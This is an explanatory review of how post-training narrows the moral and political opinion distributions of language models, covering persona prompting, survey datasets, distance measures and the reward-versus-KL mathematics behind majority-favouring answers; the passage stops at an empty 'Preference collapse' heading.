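# Eliciting minority moral positions from language models by persona prompting and fine-tuning

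## What does it mean for a language model to contain a minority moral view?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large collection of human writing well. The writers include people who think eating meat is wicked, people who think gambling is a sin, and many who have given little thought to either. Developers then train the model further to answer as one helpful assistant. Researchers have been studying how this further training affects moral views that few people hold. They have focused mostly on two ways of recovering such views. Persona prompting means telling the model in the prompt to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. Fine-tuning means training the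 model further on a chosen and usually small set of data.

A language model gives every token at least some probability, so in a weak sense it contains every view that anyone could write down. A useful definition of "contain" has to specify how the view is elicited and how much effort that takes.

### From base model to assistant

After the first and longest phase of training, a language model can only continue text, and is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author with a large cast of characters, because predicting the next post in a forum argument requires some model of what each participant believes and how each one writes. A base model given a moral question will continue the text as one plausible writer might, and on the next try as a different writer might.

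Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything that comes after this phase. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts together with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Next come comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

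P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Under this formula, a two-point lead means that people prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in the ideal result, each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The paper's method, direct preference optimization (DPO), aims for the same result but trains directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model.

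That multiplication never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero, but it can come close. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, the first answer's reward is two points higher, and β is 0.5. The second answer's probability then falls to about 0.2%.

Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the reward model with a rule-based checker. This stage suits mathematics and code, but moral questions have no such checker, so any effect it has on moral answers is indirect.

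Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how training is divided between the base model and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of initial training, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", then a stage for handling long documents. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the larger model, the base model took about 47 of the 56 days and post-training took nine. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so a modern base model has already seen a fair amount of assistant-like text, which matters when comparing models before and after post-training.

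At every stage, the model's output is a probability distribution. If a prompt ends with a multiple-choice question, the model puts some probability on "A", some on "B" and so on, and these probabilities are its opinion distribution on the question. An answer with a 10% probability will appear about one time in ten if the software samples at random from the distribution, but never if it always picks the most likely token. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a post-trained Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model put 67.3% on "depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", the answer that about 31% of Americans give.

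### Three kinds of minority position

A view can be in the minority in different ways, and the difference decides what sort of prompt could reach it.

A minority moral view is sometimes the usual view of a small group. Jehovah's Witnesses generally hold that accepting a blood transfusion is wrong, and hardly anybody else does. Moral opposition to homosexuality in the US is a less extreme case. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys in which 72% of White evangelical Protestants call homosexuality wrong, while 60% of all US adults have no moral objection to it. Whether a view is a minority view also depends on which population is counted. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports that 89% of Indonesians say gambling is morally wrong, while about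 two-thirds of Australians have no moral objection to it.

A minority moral view is sometimes a dissenting view within a group. In Evans and Corichi's data, 24% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic think abortion is wrong, as do 11% of atheists. On the Republican side, 20% call the death penalty wrong. The group's name is a poor guide to these views, because a prompt containing only "you are a Democrat" suggests the group's majority answer. A dissenter may also hold the national majority view, as do the 22% of White evangelicals who do not think abortion is wrong.

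Some moral views are rare in every demographic group. In the US, 96% of adults say eating meat is morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and the share who call it wrong is only 7% among adults under 30 and 2% among those over 50. Moral objection to contraception stands at 8% overall and reaches only 15% among Hispanic Catholics. Demographic details don't identify the people who hold these views, so a prompt has to describe the view itself or the reasons for it, which gives away much of the answer. Polls also cover such views poorly. Pew left out behaviours on which it expected near-universal agreement, such as murder and stealing, so its figures don't include the most unusual moral positions.

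### Retrievable at what cost?

That a view is missing from a model's ordinary answers may be no fault. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a developer would like a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but would not like the model to assert it in half of its replies. The same goes, with more room for argument, for minority moral views. Hence the interest in whether such a view is retrievable, meaning that some stated means can bring it out at some stated cost, or erased, meaning that none can. The tests in use run roughly from cheap to expensive:

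1. The default. The tester asks the question and names no perspective.
2. An instruction. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three forms: an earlier survey answer that reveals the group, a short biographical statement, and an order to pretend to be a member. Base models do not reliably follow orders, so Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, placed the question in an interview transcript in which the participant has just said, for instance, that they are a Democrat.
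3. Examples in the prompt. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, supplied five similar questions together with the group's real answer percentages.
4. A direct question about the group, such as what percentage of Republicans would choose each option.
5. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This takes access to the model's insides and a set of labelled examples.
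6. Brief fine-tuning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences? (2026)* gives a controlled version, in which the researchers trained three base models on collections of text where a fixed share, from none to all in steps of a tenth, reflected one group's opinion.

A direct question takes no more effort than an instruction, but it comes later in the list because success on it is weaker evidence that the model contains the view. A model can report that about 4% of Americans object to eating meat and still be unable to write a convincing sentence as one of them. Fine-tuning results are even harder to interpret, because the new data may have introduced the view. The view was probably in the model already if it appears after a handful of examples and carries over to questions they didn't cover. If it takes thousands of examples and doesn't extend beyond them, fine-tuning more likely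 taught the model the view.

Failing to elicit a view with prompts doesn't prove that the view has been erased from the model, because a better prompt might still elicit it. Failure on all six tests would be decent evidence of erasure. Much of the research reports failure on only the first two, which is rather weak evidence.

A model may reproduce only the stance of a minority moral view, such as the survey answer "morally wrong". Somebody who actually holds the view also has reasons and can apply them to new cases. Someone who objects to meat because they care about animal suffering will probably accept meat grown from cells in a laboratory and may not mind people eating oysters. Someone who objects because they think killing pollutes the killer might judge those cases differently, even though both give the same survey answer. A model can also justify a stance with reasons that reflect a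 stereotype of the people it is asked to represent, as it did with Durmus and colleagues' question about unmarried sex. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model moved to 73.9% "morally unacceptable", and its written answer cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Only about 31% of Russians give that answer, while 42.1% choose "morally acceptable", to which the model gave 0.5%.

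Multiple-choice surveys measure the bare stance and nothing else, which is worth remembering because most of the evidence comes from them.

### Where the human answers come from

To say that a model has lost a view, we need to know how many people hold it. The main American source for this is Pew's American Trends Panel, about 10,000 adults recruited by mail from a random sample of household addresses. Pew pays them, lends tablets to some without internet access, and weights the answers to correct for who responds. Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of the panel's polls, from 2017 to 2021, into a dataset called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 US groups, each defined by a single trait such as age, religion, income or party.

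Few questions in OpinionQA are strictly moral. One asks whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume, but others ask about driverless cars, trust in scientists, or how many of the guns in the respondent's home are loaded. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, distinguish opinions, which timely polls capture, from values, the deeper ethical and cultural beliefs that tend to change slowly. Most results about "views" in language models concern opinions, and how well these results apply to moral judgments is an open question.

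The World Values Survey is an academic study of social, political, economic, religious and cultural values that allows comparisons between countries. Its organisers release a new wave every five to ten years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and that the questionnaire is available in over 50 languages. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 of the survey's questions with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys to make GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 138 countries according to *Group Preference Optimization* (2023).

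All of these have limits that bear on small minorities. A national sample of 1,000 includes about ten people who hold a view shared by 1% of the population. GlobalOpinionQA represents each country by one distribution, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this overlooks the variety of opinion within it. Polls also go out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models whose training text runs into 2024 and 2025 with answers that Pew collected in 2019, and nobody knows which year's public such a model should match.

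### Three ways to read a model's answer

The human data in this comparison are percentages. Three common methods for getting comparable percentages from a model can give different results.

The oldest method is to read the next-token probabilities for the option letters in a multiple-choice question. Santurkar and colleagues did this, set the "refused" option aside, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. The method is quick and exact, and it detects even very small probabilities. However, models often favour a letter for its position in the list, regardless of the option's content. The method also leaves out the text that would have followed the letter. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, the model chose "depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments.

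Researchers can instead sample many individual answers from the model and count them. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this emulation, and the mix of answers should match the group's. They drew 100 free-text replies per question without showing the model any options, then used a second model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. The second model's sorting matched a human annotator's on 74% of a test sample. For the base models, between 79% and 87% of replies were usable. Meister and colleagues use fewer queries by asking for 30 answers in a single response.

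Small samples often miss rare views. If a model expresses a view in 3% of its responses, 30 independent draws will miss it about 40% of the time, and 100 draws about 5% of the time. Not finding a view in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost it.

The third way is estimation, in which the tester asks the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. This measures the model's information about the group, but the model's answers may not match that information. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest next-token probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models.

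A small experiment by Meister and colleagues shows how much the choice of method can matter. They gave a model the bias of a coin and had it simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. The prompt had included the bias, so the error came from the method of reading the model's answer. The same kind of error could make a model appear to have lost a minority view.

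### Measuring the distance

With two distributions in hand, a researcher needs a number for how far apart they are. Total variation distance adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |h(i) − m(i)|

where h(i) is the share of people who choose option i and m(i) is the model's share. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common, and it equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two to match.

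It ignores order, though. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a population in which everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" have the same total variation from that population, although the first is plainly nearer. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many answers would have to move and how many steps each must travel along the scale. One computes it by taking the running total of each distribution and adding up the gaps between the totals. For N ordered options the largest possible distance is N − 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

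alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

When the answer options have no natural order, as in much of GlobalOpinionQA, researchers tend to use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

For example, a question might have three ordered options (always, sometimes or never acceptable). A group's answers split 60/30/10 across them, and Model A's split 95/5/0. The differences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.35. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, which are 0.60 and 0.90 for the group and 0.95 and 1.00 for the model. Those gaps are 0.35 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.45. The alignment score is 1 − 0.45/2, or 0.775.

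One person in ten in this group thinks the behaviour is never acceptable, but Model A never gives that answer. Its score still looks respectable compared with the range of about 0.66 to 0.83 that Santurkar and colleagues report for ideological and income groups.

| | Always | Sometimes | Never | Total variation | Wasserstein | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 60% | 30% | 10% | | | |
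| Model A | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.775 |
| Model B | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.775 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model B makes a different error, doubling the minority answer's share, but gets the same three scores as Model A. The model in the last row has no information about the group and spreads its answers evenly, yet it does almost as well on alignment and better on total variation. Liu and colleagues found this effect in real data. They compared the percentages one Olmo model stated with opinion in 66 countries and regions, and Mongolia had the second-best alignment, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. This happened because Mongolian opinion happens to be spread almost evenly over the options.

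Averaging over questions makes the loss even harder to see. If Model A matched the group perfectly on nine other questions, its score over the ten would be 0.9775. Comparing only the most common answers would also miss the loss, since Model A and the group agree on "always acceptable". The direct check is to compare, for each question, the minority answer's share among people with its share in the model. Here the shares are 10% and 0%, and for Durmus and colleagues' question about unmarried sex they are 31% among Americans and 0.8% in the model tested.

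## Which opinions do base models express that post-trained models do not?

In an early study, Santurkar and colleagues put the OpinionQA questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had been post-trained on human demonstrations or feedback. The prompts named no perspective, so the results describe the models' defaults, and they mostly concern opinions rather than moral judgments. Each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the American public as a whole more than any of the models did.

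The base models' opinions best matched those of people on low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models best matched those of liberals, the well-educated, the wealthy and people who are not religious. AI21's post-trained model kept roughly the base pattern, so post-training does not always cause this shift. The crowdworkers used in post-training may be one cause. OpenAI had described those who worked on an earlier model as mostly young, often with a college degree, and almost never over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that crowdworkers caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who worked on the models tested.

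This does not mean that a model has moved closer to liberals. The scores below use the alignment measure from the previous section, on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
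| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The post-trained model fits all of these groups worse than the base model does. Liberals and the wealthy rank highest only because their scores fell least. Part of the change may not come from post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003's predecessor on a different base model, code-davinci-002.

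text-davinci-003 represented liberals less well than base models did because its answers hardly varied. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's real answers on contentious topics until nearly everybody gave the group's most common answer. The model's answers came close to these sharpened versions of liberals and moderates. Post-training reduced conservative positions most, but it also removed dissent among liberals. Although the model's answers look thoroughly Democratic, they leave out the views of Democrats who disapprove of Biden.

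All nine models poorly represented the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons, and people who often attend religious services. The differences between groups are small. For davinci, the score is 0.770 for people aged 65 and over and 0.795 for adults under 30. In text-davinci-003, the age gap almost disappears (0.698 against 0.700) because the score fell further for young people. Any shortage of older people's opinions seems to begin in the base model, probably because older people wrote less of the training text.

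A political lean is also a poor guide to any particular topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both sided with conservatives.

Prompts helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three kinds of prompt and kept whichever worked best on each question, which biases the results upward. Most models improved by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. After steering, davinci still outscored text-davinci-003 for all 22 groups, with 0.845 against 0.748 for conservatives and 0.828 against 0.773 for liberals.

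There is reason to doubt the base models' lead, though. By default, ada, the smallest of the nine models, with 350 million parameters, fit every ideology and income group best. This is probably because it spread its answers fairly evenly, which the alignment score rewards, rather than because it had learned the most about American opinion. A fair test needs to compare the same model before and after post-training, with evenly spread answers as a baseline.

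### What later work changed

The liberal lean of the 2023 models persists in newer ones. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight newer models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored their political values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this average is not significantly different from zero.

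Recent explanations focus less on who the crowdworkers were. In controlled experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that models' opinions became more lopsided than those in their post-training data. The size of this effect depended on the training methods and their order. A modest imbalance among labellers could therefore produce a large one in the model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes between expressing a narrow range of views by default and losing the ability to take another view on request, and finds that one-sided training can cause both.

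*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent several kinds of moral concern internally, and that post-training strengthens or weakens these representations but doesn't create them.

### The same models before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions: Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 ("B" stands for billions of parameters). They used 59 four-option questions from Pew's 2019 survey on economic inequality, so the results concern economic opinion, not moral judgment. They tested each model with no group specified and with each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with upper incomes, and Protestants.

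The researchers tested each model on both emulation and estimation. For estimation, they took one set of percentages from each post-trained model. They had each base model complete a half-written list of percentages, and averaged several completions because these were less stable. The table gives average errors over the seven conditions. With four options, the Wasserstein error can be as high as 3.

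| | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
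| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, the base model matched the human answers more closely than the post-trained model in every comparison. About 46% of the post-trained Qwen model's answers would have to change to match the human ones, against 26% for its base model. In all 21 combinations of model and condition, the post-trained models were further from the human answers, measured by total variation, than an even split across the answer options. An even split would therefore have given a better estimate of the spread of Republican opinion on these questions than asking one of these models to play Republicans.

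The main reason post-trained models leave out opinions that base models express is that their replies are repetitive. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that replies to the same question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences after post-training, even though they sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which gives unlikely words more of a chance.

Estimation, by contrast, improved with post-training for the Qwen model and the larger Olmo model and barely changed for the small one. The contrast is clearest in the 32B Olmo model. After post-training, its error was 0.185 when it stated the distribution and 0.427 when it acted out the same people. The model still contained information about how the public divides, but its own answers did not reflect it.

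Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answering as a Democrat is an assistant character playing a Democrat, and that this extra layer reduces the variety of its answers. They concede that post-training might instead make all output more uniform, with no character involved.

Some of the gap could come from the prompts, which differed between the two kinds of model. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to simulate a participant. In a side experiment using next-token probabilities from Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6B to 14B, the base model had the smaller error at every size. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompts still differed and the 14B base model did little better than predicting equal shares.

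### What each error does to a minority view

Overall error doesn't show whether a model distinguishes one group from another. So Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the difference between the groups in each of the 15 possible pairs of the six named groups, among both real and simulated respondents. Compared with the differences among real respondents, those simulated by base models were about 70% as large, while those simulated by post-trained models were roughly twice as large.

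Suppose that 60% of one group and 20% of another call some behaviour wrong, a gap of 40 points. A base model that keeps 70% of that gap would give something like 54% and 26%. It would still express the first group's distinctive view, slightly understated, and the minority view in each group, slightly overstated. A post-trained model that doubles the gap would give 80% and 0%. It would exaggerate the first group's usual view, halve the dissent within that group from 40% to 20%, and omit the 20% of the second group who think the behaviour wrong.

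| | Group 1 says "wrong" | Group 2 says "wrong" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Gap at 70% of human size | 54% | 26% | 28 points |
| Gap at twice human size | 80% | 0% | 80 points |

The average difference between personas can hide errors on individual questions. If each persona gives the same answer nearly every time, any two personas will either agree almost completely on a question or disagree almost completely. If 70% of one group and 55% of another accept a behaviour, both personas will answer "acceptable", and the 15-point difference disappears. If the figures on another question are 60% and 40%, the 20-point difference becomes nearly 100. The average difference rises from 17.5 points to about 50, even though one of the two differences has disappeared. On both questions, the model has dropped the dissenters in each group.

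The two errors harm different minorities. If moral questions follow the same pattern as economic ones, post-trained models underrepresent dissenters within a group, such as the 24% of Democrats who think abortion is wrong. They may well still express the usual view of a small group, but in a cruder form. Base models represent dissenters better but blur what is distinctive about a small group, which does more harm the smaller and more unusual the group is.

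The base models were also better at ranking which groups differ most. The rank correlation between simulated and human differences was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. The correlation for the small post-trained Olmo model was low enough that it could be due to chance.

Post-training increased error unevenly across the political spectrum, much as it had in 2023. On average across the three pairs, the total variation error rose from 0.27 to 0.40 for the very liberal and from 0.28 to 0.50 for the very conservative. Politics can't fully explain the differences, because the second-largest increase was for people with upper incomes, from 0.26 to 0.46.

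### Where in post-training the variety goes

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models only before and after post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage, using 13 saved versions of the model and 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, story writing and contested questions. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between outputs after each has been converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It is 0 when all the outputs mean the same and approaches 1 as their meanings diverge.

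The comparison covers three lineages trained from the same base model. The reasoning lineage (Think) and the Instruct lineage both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third, RL-Zero, uses only the reinforcement learning step. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
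|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The two assistants end up with nearly the same variety but lose it at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the training data. The Think model lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. The Instruct model was fine-tuned on examples from a wider range of sources, and more of its variety survived until DPO. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Further training can evidently restore variety lost in post-training, although these results don't show whether the old answers came back or new ones replaced them.

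Semantic diversity fell more steeply on value questions. The researchers used the PRISM dataset to check whether post-training imposes one perspective on contested topics. The base model's semantic diversity on PRISM was 0.408. In the Think lineage, it dropped to 0.100 after supervised fine-tuning and finished at 0.091. In the Instruct lineage, it finished at 0.090. Both lineages therefore lost 78%. A related measure, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both.

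The wording became more varied after post-training, even though the range of opinions narrowed. In the Think lineage, the score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.74. This score doesn't measure variety of opinion, because people can state opposite positions in almost the same words, as in "I think eating meat is wrong" and "I don't think eating meat is wrong", and can state one position in many different ways. For example, an assistant might write sixteen answers saying that meat is a personal choice on which thoughtful people differ, each with a new opening and new examples. Those answers would score higher on a count of different phrases than a set of repetitive replies that contained four distinct positions.

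Asking the Think model to answer without writing out its reasoning made little difference on PRISM (diversity was 0.102), because the narrowing is in the model's parameters.

The 78% figure does not measure how many moral positions were lost, because semantic distance responds to topic and style as well as to stance. Karouzos and colleagues say that their measures cannot show which perspectives a model has lost. They also ran a classifier that judges whether two outputs contradict each other. Scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreements. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers therefore contradicted each other almost as much as the base model's, either because several stances survived or because the model was inconsistent.

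Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the removal of wrong outputs from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for under 10% of the fall in variety on one coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Moral answers can't be checked this way, but base models do ramble, as the unusable replies in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews showed. On PRISM, a judge model preferred the finished Think model's answers to the base model's 94% of the time. It preferred the RL-Zero models' answers only 52% to 63% of the time, so the lineage that kept its variety had improved much less as an assistant.

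### How good a record are base models?

Base models do better in these comparisons, but their competitors are weak. On total variation, Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models beat a baseline that gives every answer an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so they usually put their answers near the right part of the scale even when they got the exact shares wrong.

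The 11 wins have a political pattern. The base models beat equal shares in all six comparisons for Democrats and the very liberal, and in none of the six for Republicans and the very conservative. Most of this pattern comes from the equal-shares baseline, not from a liberal skew in the models. On economic questions, conservatives' answers are closer to an even split, so equal shares had an error of only 0.24 for the very conservative, compared with 0.34 for the very liberal. The base models' errors for these groups were much closer, at 0.28 for the very conservative and 0.27 for the very liberal. Their errors were 0.29 for Republicans and 0.25 for Democrats, which suggests a small liberal skew.

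A base model reflects the views of the people who wrote its training text, and the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested matched some groups' opinions more closely than others'. A view that people seldom write down, or write down only to mock, could be missing or distorted before post-training begins. The Pew survey dates from 2019, which also adds some noise to the comparison.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the matched models have only 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers do not release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the systems that most people use. Claude Opus 4.6 could be tested only on estimation, where it had the lowest error of any model, but its error was lower for the very liberal (0.12) than for the very conservative (0.17).

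## Why does post-training favour majority answers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the balance between earning reward and staying close to the base model decides how much of a minority answer survives. For each prompt, the ideal result is the probability distribution π over responses that maximises

E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the base model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over the trained model's own responses. It is zero if nothing has changed. In this form, which Dierking and colleagues use, a larger β means a weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues, whose formula appeared in the first section, use β for the weight of the penalty, so a β of 0.1 in their notation is a β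 of 10 here.

In the notation used here, their solution becomes:

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Any other distribution π scores lower than π* on the objective, by exactly (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*).

With only two answers, odds are easier to work with than probabilities. If the minority answer receives Δ less reward than the majority answer, training multiplies its odds by exp(−βΔ). Suppose the minority answer starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and receives 0.5 less reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means people prefer the majority answer only about 62% of the time.

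| β | Odds multiplied by | Minority answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 20% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.082 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.17% |

At β = 10 the minority answer turns up about once in 600 replies, so a sample of 100 will usually miss it.

The pressure comes from the first term, average reward, which rises whenever probability moves from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one, however small the difference. Without a penalty, the best model therefore gives the highest-scoring answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning generally, the reward objective creates this pressure, the penalty only opposes it, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

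### Never quite zero

The formula can't reduce an answer's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of actions and concludes that the penalty prevents "mode collapse", in which a model's outputs shrink to one or a few. That conclusion holds only if collapse requires the other answers' probabilities to reach exactly zero. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance meets the paper's condition, but the model would almost never give it.

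The formula gives some reason to think minority answers can be retrieved after post-training. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities, and anyone who knew the rewards could divide out their effect to recover the base model's distribution. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt that asks for a particular group's view has its own rewards. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that do as asked, the minority answer can become more likely under that prompt, even though it becomes less likely under the default one.

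A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training against an answer on one prompt can weaken it on another. Developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum, and some drop the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, and Dierking and colleagues note that the best possible fit to a single target response puts all the probability on that response. An answer's probability is a poor measure of whether the model can still recognise the position or argue for it. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training took away most of a model's ability to pick out the answer that matched the opposing view, and a little further training restored it.

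Lambert argues that reinforcement learning should preserve more of what a model has already learned than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Fine-tuning averages over the responses in the training data, so the model has to spread its probability to cover all of them, which takes probability away from old material. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses, so it can settle on one high-reward cluster and ignore the others. Because it only has to move the cluster that the model is sampling from, it can leave everything else where it was. This suggests that the model will keep what it has learned on other topics, but it is much less reassuring about a minority answer to the question being trained on, because that answer is one of the clusters that reinforcement learning can ignore.

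### How pooled annotators create the gap

A reward gap doesn't require anyone to dislike the minority answer strongly. It only requires developers to pool the choices of people who disagree. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap for any split:

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of annotators who prefer the majority answer. If they divide 55 to 45, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Starting from a model that gives the two answers equally often, β = 10 turns that into about 88 to 12.

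| Annotators' split | Minority share at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 55 / 45 | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 60 / 40 | 40% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 70 / 30 | 30% | 1.4% | 0.02% |

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used a β of 10 for direct preference optimization, so this setting is not unusual.

The same gap of 0.20 would appear if 45 annotators in 100 firmly held the other view, or if all 100 wavered and chose it 45% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as noise around a single scale of quality. Going with the better-liked answer loses little if all the annotators waver, but it overrules nearly half of them if 45 firmly disagree.

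Post-training favours the majority view among annotators, which may not be the public's. If the base model gives the answer 20% of the time and annotators prefer it 55 to 45, post-training at β = 10 raises its share to 65%. Post-training can therefore promote a view that few people hold, if annotators prefer it.

These calculations assume that annotators choose the response that states their own opinion. But annotators also judge tone, clarity and helpfulness, and often both responses avoid taking a side. The results are best read as estimates of what happens when differences of opinion do affect the comparisons.

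### Preference collapse

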